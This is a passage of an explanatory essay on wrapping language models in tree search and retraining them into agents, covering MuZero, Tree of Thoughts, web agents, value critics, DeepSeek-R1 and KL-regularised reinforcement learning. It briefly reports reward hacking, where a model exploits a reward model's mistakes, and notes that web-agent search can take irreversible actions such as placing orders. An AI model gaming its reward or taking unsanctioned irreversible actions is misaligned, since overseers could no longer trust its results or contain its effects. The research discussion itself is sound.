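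But 10¹⁴ is still very large, and many of those sentences differ only in wording. Eric Jang, who had recently built a Go program, told the podcaster Patel that a language model would most likely never sample the same continuation twice. In that case *n* never rises above 1, and each average in AlphaZero's formula contains only one estimate, so the formula can't usefully guide the search.

The usual remedy is to make each branch a larger piece of text and limit the search to a short list of these pieces. *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) compares two sizes. With single tokens, the search allowed up to 50 options at each step and a depth of 64. With sentences, the model wrote a few possible next steps, and the search chose among them after duplicates were dropped. For school mathematics problems, six options and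 a depth of eight were enough, which makes a complete tree of about 1.7 million paths. *DeepSearch* (2025) instead cuts the text every 256 tokens, so an answer of 16,384 tokens has at most 64 levels. In a computer task, the natural unit is a command.

A language model can write the list of actions that the sceptic found missing, but the search can then consider only the actions on that list. A short list makes revisits possible but may leave out the best action. If the model writes a good next step 1% of the time, a list of six samples has about a 6% chance of including it, and a list of 50 has about a 39% chance.

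### Predicting the next situation

Tree search hardly needs a world model when the task is to write a proof, because the next situation is the text so far plus a new sentence. Buying a ticket is different, because the search needs a prediction of what the website will do. Larger actions make their results harder to predict. A chess move changes a few squares, but the result of "find the cheapest way to get there" might be several pages of information.

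MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, shows that tree search can use a learned world model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes a network that replaces the game's rules inside the search tree. The network turns the current position into a list of numbers, predicts how an action changes those numbers, and uses the result to predict a prior, a value and any immediate reward. It has to predict only what the search uses, so it doesn't need to reproduce the board.

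MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. When the researchers gave it 10 seconds per move in Go, about 100 times as long as in training, it still played as well as a search that used the true rules. In Atari games, extra search helped much less and the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there. MuZero weakens the objection that tree search needs known rules, but it was still given a fixed set of actions (18 in Atari), the legal moves at the root of the search, and a score to learn from.

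A language model can also write the world model as a program instead of predicting each situation itself. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes that such a program gives the same answer every time and can be inspected. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues gave a language model the rules of a game and records of random play, and had it write Python code for the legal moves, their effects and when the game ends. They ran the code on the recorded games and had the model correct any errors. They tested ten games, four of them new, and in nine of the ten, tree search with this code matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly.

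The language model also wrote value functions, but the researchers had no correct values to test them against, so they generated several and kept the one that won a tournament among them. This works well for games, where a program can easily play thousands of matches, but it isn't available for most things people do.

Checking the world model can also give false confidence. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) studied a small board game with a tie-break rule that decides 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A world model without this rule passed a test on random games with 100% accuracy and was right about at least 98% of the positions the search visited. Yet an agent planning with it scored 40% against an opponent that had the true rules, compared with 49.5% when both sides had them.

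The probability that a test of N random games misses a rule that comes up in a share *r* of them is (1 − r)ᴺ. For the tie-break rule, this is 60% with 20 games and 8% with 100. But a planner heads for the positions that matter most, and the test may rarely have reached those. The GPT-5 models that Aguilar Martín tested could turn written rules into code, but they never worked out the missing rule from games, even with extra examples. Nobody has written down most of the rules for how a website or an office works.

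### One model for every part

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) gave the clearest demonstration that one language model can fill all the roles. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, they trained a 2.7-billion-parameter network with the same architecture as the Gemini language models. It learned chess, Connect Four, Hex and Chess960 (chess with a shuffled starting position) from games written as text.

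The model reads a position and a move, then writes out the resulting position, legal moves with a value for each, and the best move. If the game is over, it gives the result. A single answer therefore provides the world model, the legal actions, the value function and the test for whether the game has ended. The search program computes the prior from the values. It divides 95% of the probability among the five highest-valued moves, giving most to the best one, and spreads the other 5% evenly over all legal moves.

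The model had a chess rating of 2923 without search, 2988 with 100 simulations per move, and 3209 with 2,000. The 286-point gain from 2,000 simulations means that version should score about 84% against the model without search. No chess engine supplied legal moves or values during the search. The ratings are rough estimates, as Schultz and colleagues acknowledge, because the team calibrated them against engines' ratings in fast games, while 2,000 simulations took 12 minutes per move on average.

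The world model was good enough for deep search. On chess puzzles, it wrote the next position correctly essentially every time, and on randomly generated boards unlike anything in real play it was right 99.6% of the time. At that rate, it would get every position in a ten-move line right 96% of the time. When an answer broke the required format, the program gave that branch a value of minus infinity so the search would avoid it. This catches garbled answers but misses errors in correctly formatted ones, such as a knight on the wrong square.

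Kokotajlo's wrapper clearly works here, but the model inside it isn't the kind of text predictor he had in mind. It trained only on games and can't hold a conversation. The values it learned from came from specialised engines. For chess alone, Stockfish supplied 54.3 billion estimates of the winning chances after a given move in a given position. In training, the researchers didn't score the model on predicting the positions in its prompts, because they wanted it to use its capacity on the answers. The study shows that a language-model architecture can learn all the parts a search needs when something else supplies the right answers, but not that it can learn them by reading ordinary text.

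### Writing the search as text

Schultz and colleagues also trained a version that searches without an outside program. They took search trees with values from Stockfish, wrote each one out as a single long text, and fine-tuned the model to produce such texts. Given a position and a tree size, the model writes the most promising moves with their values, follows each one to the next position, rates the replies there, carries the results back to the starting position, and then names its move.

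In one example, the model first rated a move to d6 highest. After writing out three lines of play one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. Its playing rating rose as the researchers allowed it larger trees. It followed the requested tree shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions, so it had learned the procedure and not just the format of the text.

In a won position, this version sometimes moved its pieces around aimlessly, because its search examples didn't teach it the quickest way to win. The researchers ended these games once one side was far enough ahead. A value function alone can cause this behaviour, because if ten moves all have a winning chance of nearly 100%, the values give no reason to choose the one that finishes the game.

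When a model writes out its search as text, the two routes that Kokotajlo suggested in 2020, retraining and wrapping in tree search, become harder to distinguish. The model learns the search procedure through retraining and then needs only an ordinary loop to use it. A model could also learn to abandon a bad idea in its written reasoning without following a fixed tree.

### Where would the values come from?

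Chess engines can rate any position, and those ratings can be checked against the result of the game. For text, the simplest substitute is to ask a language model to rate its own progress. Feng and colleagues found such self-ratings unreliable and instead trained a separate value function on attempts with known results. This works for tasks with known answers, but even then an unfinished attempt can be difficult to judge. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model, reports that an AlphaZero-style search was tried and abandoned, partly because it was hard to train a value model for individual steps.

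Without a value function, a program can evaluate each branch by playing it out to the end, but this is expensive with a large model. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a search tree for one mathematics problem used up to 20 million tokens and cost about $100.

Schultz and colleagues call the design of good value functions for conversation an open question. *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (2023) estimates value by asking the model. Its program tries to persuade someone to donate to Save the Children, a task close to the one domain where the sceptic of 2020 thought search might work. During the search, ChatGPT plays the other person. To rate a point in the conversation, the program adds a question about whether that person would like to donate and has ChatGPT answer it ten times.

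This gives the search all the parts it needs without any game rules or engine. But the same model predicts the replies and rates how persuasive the conversation was. If it overestimates how well people respond to flattery, the search will find flattering conversations and rate them highly. As with the ticket for the wrong day, more simulations will only make the program more confident in this mistake until it gets a reply from a real person.

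## Does search around a language model help outside board games?

In 2023 and 2024, several groups reported large gains from wrapping language models in tree search for puzzles, question answering and tasks on websites, although search can also make a model more confident in its own mistakes. Much of the gain depended on what the program around the model could check.

### Early wrappers

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one answer is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 propose possible next equations and rate whether the remaining numbers could still make 24, while the program kept the five best options at each step. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used one model both to choose moves and to predict their results in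 a block-stacking puzzle. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tried search on short programming exercises, a simulated shopping site and questions that require looking things up in Wikipedia. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) tried it on realistic copies of popular websites.

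| Wrapper | Model | Task | Without search | With search | Help from outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | GPT-4 (post-trained) | Game of 24 | 4% | 74% | None |
| Hao and colleagues | LLaMA-33B (base) | Stacking blocks | 3% | 64% | A list of legal moves and a check against the goal |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-3.5 (post-trained) | Wikipedia questions | 32% | 63% | Verdict on each answer |
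| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-3.5 (post-trained) | Shopping | 28% | 38% | Score for each purchase, return to earlier pages |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-4 (post-trained) | Short programs | 80% | 93% | Results of running the code on tests the model wrote |
| Koh and colleagues | GPT-4o (post-trained) | Websites with images | 19% | 26% | Reset of the website after each trial |
| Koh and colleagues | GPT-4o (post-trained) | Websites, text only | 15% | 19% | Reset of the website after each trial |

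The block puzzle is the closest of these to what Kokotajlo proposed in 2020, because LLaMA-33B was a text predictor with no further training. When it wrote out a plan without search, it solved 17% of the two-move puzzles and almost none of the longer ones. With search, it solved all the two-move puzzles, 88% of the four-move puzzles and 42% of the six-move puzzles. GPT-4, a much stronger model, solved 40% of the six-move puzzles without search.

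But in the block puzzle, the program supplied the list of legal moves and gave a very large reward to any plan whose predicted result matched the goal, much as the rules of chess supply the legal moves and define a win. On school mathematics, where LLaMA-33B had to generate and rate the steps itself, search scored 51.6%, against 46.8% for taking the most common of ten ordinary answers. The sceptic of 2020 had already accepted that search around a GPT might work where there are few possible actions, and the block puzzle is such a case.

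The 63% Wikipedia result also needs some discounting, because the program had up to 50 attempts and learned after each one whether its answer was right. When Zhou and colleagues gave an agent without search 50 attempts, it reached 38%, and 250 attempts raised that only to 42%. So search did add something beyond repetition, but we shouldn't expect an agent to score 63% without feedback on its answers.

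Search without outside help had its best result on the Game of 24. GPT-4 solved 74% of games with search, but only 49% without it, even when one correct answer in 100 attempts counted as a solution. About 60% of the ordinary attempts had already failed after the first equation, and the search could drop many of these bad starts early. GPT-4 could often recognise them because it is easy to see that numbers like 1, 2 and 3 are too small to make 24. An agent halfway through a long task can rarely judge its progress so easily.

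In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated that running a model inside Tree of Thoughts costs about 100 times as much as running it normally. They estimated a multiple of about 80 for the search Zhou and colleagues used on programming exercises.

### Why the judge is the bottleneck

Search produces more candidates, which helps only if a judge can identify the good ones. The judge can be a value function, a set of tests or the model's evaluation of its own work.

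The simplest kind of search makes several independent attempts and submits one that the judge accepts. Suppose a share *p* of attempts are right, and the judge gives the wrong verdict on a share *e* of right attempts and the same share of wrong ones. The share of accepted attempts that are right is then

p(1 − e) / [p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e]

If 10% of attempts are right and the judge errs 10% of the time, it accepts a right answer in 9% of attempts (0.1 × 0.9) and a wrong answer in another 9% (0.9 × 0.1). Only half of the answers it accepts are right, so making more attempts can't raise the success rate above 50%.

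With eight attempts, the judge accepts at least one about 80% of the time, which gives a success rate of about 40%. At least one of the eight is right 57% of the time, so a perfect judge would achieve 57%. Other error rates give these results:

| Judge's error rate | Success with 8 attempts | Limit with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 31% |
| 10% | 40% | 50% |
| 1% | 55% | 92% |
| 0% | 57% | 100% |

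Search needs a more accurate judge on harder tasks. If only 1% of attempts are right, a judge that errs 10% of the time limits success to about 8%, because the wrong attempts it accepts far outnumber the right ones. Raising that limit to 50% would require a judge that errs only 1% of the time. This is a problem because people mostly want search for tasks on which a single attempt usually fails.

Asking the judge several times can help, unless it makes the same mistake every time. If three verdicts are independent and each is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, which raises the limit in the first example from 50% to 79%.

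Koh and colleagues tested their web agent on 200 tasks to measure how much the judge mattered. The judge, GPT-4o, looked at screenshots of each page the search reached and reported whether the task was done, had failed or was on track. The agent succeeded at 24.5% of the tasks without search, 28.5% when it searched with one verdict per page, and 37.0% when it averaged 20 verdicts per page. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o's verdicts with the benchmark's own check of success, it reached 43.5%.

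Even with that exact check, the agent failed more than half the tasks. It could take at most five actions per task, and the search could choose only among actions GPT-4o proposed.

### How accurate does the judge have to be?

Tree search depends more on the judge than the simple method above does, because it uses the judge's ratings to decide which unfinished attempts to continue. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, tested how good those ratings must be. They had CodeLlama-13B, a post-trained model for programming, write database queries and short programs to solve school mathematics problems. They compared tree search with re-ranking, which generates five complete programs and submits the highest-rated one.

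The first experiment used an artificial judge that had access to the right answers but reversed its ratings a set share of the time. When the judge was right 80% of the time or less, tree search consistently did worse than re-ranking. At 90%, tree search improved sharply and began to outperform re-ranking.

This may be partly because their search rated each partial program by its highest-rated completion. Suppose the search completes a hopeless partial program five times, and the judge has a 10% chance of overrating each completion. There is then a 41% chance that at least one gets a high rating, and the search may commit to the hopeless program. AlphaZero's search averages its evaluations, so one bad evaluation does less damage.

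Chen and colleagues then tested real language models as judges, giving them pairs of one right and one wrong program. CodeLlama-13B chose the right program in 58% of the pairs from an easier set of database questions and 49% from a harder set, which is no better than chance. In half of the mistakes the researchers examined, it had chosen a program that didn't run. When they ran the programs and gave it the results, its accuracy rose to 84% on the easier set and 80% on the harder one. GPT-3.5 reached 90% and 89% with the same information.

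This still wasn't enough to make tree search worthwhile. On the easier database questions, CodeLlama-13B got 62.3% right by just writing its most likely answer. Using its own unaided ratings to guide a tree search lowered this to 55.5%. The best judge was a version of CodeLlama fine-tuned for judging and given the results of running the programs. With this judge, tree search got 67.5% right and re-ranking got 70.3%. On the harder questions, tree search with the same judge took an average of 266 seconds per question, compared with 16 for re-ranking. Tree search scored slightly higher than re-ranking on the mathematics problems, but the difference was not statistically significant.

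The accuracy a judge needs depends on how often the model's attempts are right, as the formula shows, so the 90% threshold won't apply everywhere. The models are also old, and GPT-4 Turbo already judged 94% of the mathematics pairs correctly. The more lasting finding is that running the programs, which gave the judges evidence from outside the model, improved their accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, more than fine-tuning alone did.

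### Proofs that a computer can check

Search works best in domains where a program can check the result exactly. In formal mathematics, people write proofs in a language such as Lean, whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero-style search to write such proofs. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad after people had translated them into Lean.

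An exact checker makes even a very low success rate useful. If one attempt in a thousand is right, 5,000 independent attempts will include a right one more than 99% of the time, and the checker will find it. If a judge that errs 1% of the time replaces the checker, an attempt it accepts will be right only about 9% of the time, no matter how many attempts are made.

Lean also provides an exact world model, because it shows after each step what remains to be proved. It doesn't show whether the remaining claims are true or how hard they are, so the search still needs a value function. But the result of every finished attempt is known with certainty, so the value function can be trained on reliable examples.

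A step in a Lean proof is text and may introduce a new mathematical object, so there is no short list of legal moves. A language model can propose candidate steps instead, and Lean's checker rejects the invalid ones. This suggests that the lack of such a list, which the sceptic of 2020 saw as a serious obstacle, hinders search less than the lack of a checker would.

Results are harder to check in programming than in formal proof, but easier than in ordinary life. Tests can show that a program fails, but a program may pass them and still be wrong in a case they don't cover.

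### Why DeepSeek gave up on tree search

AlphaZero used search to improve its network, then used the better network to search again. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried the same cycle on a language model. It had the model divide its answers into steps and used tree search with a trained value model to find answers to a set of questions. It then trained both models on the results and repeated the process.

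*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for the failure. First, a text can continue in far more ways than a chess game can, so DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could try from each point. The model then tended to get stuck on answers that were better than their close alternatives but not good overall. Second, the value model guided every step of the search, but it was hard to train one that could rate individual steps accurately, so the cycle of improvement never started.

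DeepSeek had similar trouble with reward models that score each step of a solution. It is often unclear what counts as a step and hard to tell whether a step is right. A model in training also learns to write steps that get high scores without being good.

These results are about using search to train a model. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, tree search can improve a finished model's answers if a good value model is available, and the failures do not rule out the approach. DeepSeek instead trained R1 by rewarding correct final answers, and R1 learned to check its work and try other approaches within a single text.

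### A tree or one long chain?

A model can also try out and abandon ideas in its written reasoning, so the practical question is whether tree search makes better use of a given amount of computation than one long chain of reasoning.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports a comparison in which one long chain of reasoning did better than a vote among many short answers. On mathematics competition problems from 2024, R1 solved 61.8% and wrote about 8,800 tokens of reasoning per problem. GPT-4o, which answers without long reasoning, solved 24.7% and wrote 711 tokens. Taking the most common of sixteen GPT-4o answers hardly improved its score, even though sixteen answers use more tokens than one from R1. DeepSeek explains that the sixteen answers are independent, so a mistake in one can't be used to improve another, whereas each part of a long chain can build on everything before it.

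This isn't a clean test of tree search, because the two models differ in much more than the length of their answers, and taking the most common answer involves no tree. Retraining can also be combined with taking the most common answer. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, a difficult high-school competition, and 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers.

A cleaner test would give one reasoning model the same number of tokens for tree search as for a single chain of reasoning. The count should include the branches that the search discards, as *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025) recommends. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) controls token use in this way, giving several kinds of tree search, repeated sampling and repeated revision the same budgets of 10,000 to 30,000 tokens. But it turns off long reasoning in one of its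 models, Qwen3-32B, because that reasoning would use up much of the budget. For that model, the test therefore doesn't compare tree search with its strongest competitor, a single long chain of reasoning.

Tree search is especially disadvantaged when the token budget is small. It needs a fair number of samples before its value estimates are informative, and *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (2026) points out that it may run out of tokens before producing a usable answer. Many of its branches may also be unnecessary. *Chain-in-Tree* (2025) has the model follow a single line of reasoning and branch only where this seems useful, which cut token use by 75–85% on two sets of mathematics problems, often with little or no loss of accuracy.

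For problems that a model can work through in writing, tree search now looks more like a compute-heavy supplement to a model that already reasons well than a way to create one. Acting is a little different because it can depend on facts that a model can't deduce however long it thinks, such as what is behind a closed door.

### Critics that learn from the agent's own attempts

In reinforcement learning, a value function trained alongside the policy is called a critic. Two papers from late 2026 suggest that critics have become useful for language-model agents, though mainly during training.

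Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, used ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and a small post-trained model partly trained on the game. At each step the model proposed four actions. A world model predicted what the agent would see after each one, and a critic estimated the chance of eventually completing the chore from there. The agent then took the action with the highest estimate.

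| How the agent chose its action | Games won |
|---|---|
| One proposal at random | 54.4% |
| Most common of four proposals | 56.9% |
| Critic, with an untrained language model as world model | 61.7% |
| Critic, with a trained world model | 66.4% |
| Critic, with the real result of each action | 70.4% |

This search looks only one step ahead, but it has all the parts that Kokotajlo's proposal requires, and it clearly helped. Yet the critic seems far too inaccurate to guide the search. Gao and colleagues tested it on pairs of actions with different estimated chances of success, and it ranked only 57% of the pairs correctly, well below the 90% that Chen and colleagues found necessary.

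The two figures measure different things. Chen's judges compared right programs with wrong ones, so every mistake mattered. Many choices in ALFWorld make little difference, because an agent that opens the wrong cupboard can open another next. The critic was right on 11 of the 12 pairs where one action led to success in all three trials and the other in none. The researchers also estimated most of the chances of success from only three trials per action, so some of the critic's apparent mistakes may have been errors in the estimates.

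A more basic limit was that the world model often failed to predict objects the agent hadn't yet seen. It predicted 99.7% of observations exactly when they followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% when the action revealed new objects. The earlier text doesn't describe what is in an unopened drawer, so a better model could only make a better guess, and the agent would still have to open the drawer to find out.

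Gao and colleagues then trained the policy on the critic's choices. After one round, the policy won 65.3% of games without search, up from 57.1%. When they trained it on the most common proposals instead, it won 56.9%. Their full method, which keeps updating the policy, critic and world model together, reached 87.5%, compared with 63.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning with a similar amount of practice. This method is close to the cycle that DeepSeek couldn't get to work, but in a much simpler world, where an action is a short command and a game lasts at most 40 steps.

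*FOCUS* (Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) applied a related idea to longer tasks, such as answering a difficult question by searching a collection of documents. During training, the program returns to points partway through an attempt and has the agent continue from there again. It chooses the points where another result should correct the critic's estimate most. Suppose the critic gives a half-finished search an 80% chance of success, but three new continuations all fail. The program counts the critic's estimate as one observation, so the new estimate is (0.8 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 20%.

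This training raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on the document-search questions from 29.7% to 55.4%. Reinforcement learning without a critic raised it to 48.2% with the same amount of generated text per training step. The researchers tested a model three times as large only on legal reasoning, where it scored just 2 points higher with this training than with training without a critic, a difference that could easily be chance.

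Both methods use branching only to train the agent. The finished agent runs in an ordinary loop, which avoids most of the computation that search requires and means it doesn't need to try several actions before choosing one. METR's 2024 reward model, which chose among proposed actions while the agent was working, brought no clear gain.

### Actions that cannot be undone

A chess program can consider a move without playing it. Koh and colleagues let their web agent do much the same by having it try actions on a copy of the website. To return to an earlier page, the search reset the site and repeated the actions that had led there, because the browser's back button could lose text that the agent had typed. For each decision, the search could examine up to 20 pages and try five actions from each, so it might take dozens of actions that it later discarded.

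On a real shopping site, some of the actions that the search tries and discards would place orders. The search that Zhou and colleagues used on their simulated shop likewise assumes that an agent can return to an earlier state, and Jiang and colleagues need tasks that they can copy partway through. A reset also can't undo what other people have done in the meantime. For example, someone else may buy the last seat on a train while the agent explores other options.

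Koh and colleagues suggest having a classifier recognise destructive actions and stop the search from trying them. The classifier would have to be very reliable. If the search proposes ten destructive actions and the classifier misses each with a probability of 2%, there is an 18% chance that at least one gets through. Fixed rules, such as keeping the agent off the payment page, are safer where someone knows in advance which pages are dangerous. But the search then can't explore what happens after the payment, which may be the information most useful for choosing an action.

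The alternative is to predict the result of an action instead of trying it. In the ALFWorld experiment, the agent scored 66.4% with predicted results and 70.4% with real ones. That small gap is encouraging, but a kitchen in a text game is much easier to predict than a company's reaction to an email. Search is easiest to use where an agent can work on a copy and throw it away, as in programming, spreadsheets and formal proof. When an action affects other people, the agent usually has to decide before it can see any result.

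## How does retraining turn a predictor into an agent?

Retraining changes the model's weights so that it acts better without a search program around it. Developers can have the model imitate records of good attempts, reward it for outputs that people like, or reward it for results that a program can check. DeepSeek used all three to make its reasoning model R1.

### Fine-tuning on trajectories

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt. For a ticket-buying agent, it might contain a series of web pages o₁, o₂, … and the agent's action after each one, a₁, a₂, …. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to lower

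−Σₜ ln p(aₜ | o₁, a₁, …, oₜ)

Fine-tuning on agent records uses the same log loss as pretraining, usually summed over the agent's words only. A base model might continue a record of a ticket purchase as a forum post or a story about a failed booking, but the fine-tuned model nearly always continues it as an agent buying a ticket. This is probably part of why Qin and colleagues' model improved after they added agent records to its training.

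If developers keep only the successful records, the model learns p(a | success), so it has the faults of a predictor conditioned on success, such as learning actions that succeeded only by luck. The records can come from people, a stronger model, or the model itself. *DeepSeek-R1* describes having a model answer each question several times and keeping only the correct answers, which produced about 600,000 training examples. Training on these examples is one round of the kind of retraining that improved play in the three-card game.

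Fine-tuning on recorded actions doesn't test whether the model's own actions work. The model learns what the recorded agents did in the situations they faced, and good agents rarely face the situations that a worse agent's mistakes create. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that human-written solutions often leave out where the writer checked a step or noticed an error, so a model that imitates them gets little practice at either.

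### Reward models

Reinforcement learning does depend on what the model itself produces, but something has to score the output. For a polite email or a useful summary, no program can do this reliably, so developers train a reward model on comparisons. People see two outputs and choose the better one. The usual method gives each output a score *r* and assumes that

p(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

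An output that scores one point higher then has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices. The language model then writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

The reward model can't be more reliable than the judgments it learned from. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* cites two studies in which pairs of human raters agreed 68% and 72% of the time. To judge helpfulness, DeepSeek replaced the human raters with its own language model, which judged each pair of answers four times with their order chosen at random. DeepSeek kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner.

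The language model can also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. When DeepSeek trained against its helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used these rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of training.

### The penalty for drifting

Suppose the reward model gives its highest score to one particular email. A language model trained only to maximise the score would end up writing that email every time. To prevent this, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, and maximise

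average reward − β · KL(p, p₀)

Here p₀ is the original model and p the new one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(p(x)/p₀(x)) over the new model's outputs, so it is zero if nothing has changed. The constant β sets how expensive it is to drift. The best possible solution is

p(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* interprets this as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The formula is much older than language models. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), it appears in statistical physics and control theory, and researchers on language models largely rediscovered it. It applies whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL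 Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out.

Suppose the original model gives the right answer 1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With β at 0.2, training multiplies the weight of the right answer by e⁵, about 148. Its probability becomes 0.01 × 148 / (0.01 × 148 + 0.99), about 60%. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000, and the probability rises to over 99%.

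At β = 0.2, moving further than 60% wouldn't be worth the penalty. Going from 60% to 99% would raise the average reward by 0.39 but the penalty by 0.48. Rarer answers need a smaller β:

| Original probability of the right answer | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

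Like retraining on successes, reinforcement learning leaves an answer with zero probability at zero, and it rarely rewards an answer that the model almost never produces. Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new skills, though *The Invisible Leash* (2025) found that retrained models mostly solved problems that their base models could also solve with enough attempts.

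When complete answers earn a reward of 1 or 0, the formula turns into conditioning on success as β approaches zero. Wrong answers disappear, and right answers keep their relative probabilities. Retraining and conditioning on success differ for a series of actions with uncertain results. *Advantage Matching* (2026) gives a formula for this case that weights each action by exp(Q/β) instead of exp(r/β). Q is the expected reward after the action, minus the expected penalties for later choices, if the retrained policy makes all of those choices. In the three-card game, this policy opens with a diamond 97% of the time at β = 0.1, compared with a third of the time for the predictor conditioned on success.

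The formula describes the best solution, which training may not reach. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that training on checkable answers can get stuck if the base model is poor. Flawed reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer by accident. Training then rewards the flawed reasoning, which may become more common at the expense of sound reasoning.

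### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek published an unusually complete account of reinforcement learning on a base model. The company started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and applied reinforcement learning without fine-tuning it first. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, but gave no advice on how to reason. It named the resulting model R1-Zero.

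At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. It was rewarded for correct answers, which a program checked against the known solution or by running the code on tests. A second, equally weighted reward was for using the tags. DeepSeek avoided reward models here because of the risk of reward hacking.

The training method, GRPO, compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. If answer *i* has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

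Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the 16 answers. A positive advantage means that training makes every token of the answer more likely, and a negative one that it makes every token less likely. Suppose four of the answers are right, and ignore the reward for tags. Each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, there is nothing to learn from the comparison.

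This makes very hard questions useless at first. If the model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers includes a correct one about 15% of the time. If the model is correct only 0.01% of the time, that chance falls to 0.16%.

DeepSeek set the penalty coefficient β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model p₀ with the latest version every 400 steps. GRPO rescales the rewards, so the formula for the best solution applies only loosely. If it applied exactly, a reward of 1 would multiply an answer's weight by e¹⁰⁰⁰, and each new reference model would allow the same multiplication again. So the penalty may have kept training stable, but it put almost no limit on how far the model could eventually move from the base model.

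Training took 10,400 steps and covered about 5.3 million answers. On AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On the hardest level of another set of mathematics problems, it rose from about 55% to 90%.

The answers also became much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, as the model more often re-examined its work and tried other approaches. These habits became more common because answers that contained them were more often right, although DeepSeek did not reward the habits directly. "Wait" became especially frequent after step 8,000, but DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, which may explain part of the increase.

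The pretraining data for DeepSeek-V3-Base already included some reasoning of this kind. DeepSeek says it didn't deliberately include AI-written text, but that some of the web pages in the data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

### What it cost

Training R1-Zero took about 101,000 hours on H800 chips. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining the base model took 2,664,000 hours, so reinforcement learning added about 4%. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per hour, pretraining cost $5.3 million and reinforcement learning added $202,000. These figures leave out salaries and failed experiments, but they suggest that retraining is a small addition to pretraining, much as Kokotajlo suggested in 2020 when he said it could be done "fairly easily".

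Reinforcement learning may take a larger share of the training computation in later models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) extrapolates from curves fitted to trained models and concludes that this share should grow with the total budget. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) partly disagrees. In its simplified mathematical model, pretraining always gets the largest share, and the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls. In the same model, fine-tuning alone beats reinforcement learning alone when the budget is small, because reinforcement learning gets stuck on a plateau that fine-tuning can get past.

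### How fine-tuning and reinforcement learning work together

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one answer. To make R1, DeepSeek returned to the base model and alternated between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its scores on AIME 2024 and on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, were:

| Training of DeepSeek-V3-Base | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|
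| Reinforcement learning only (R1-Zero) | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% |
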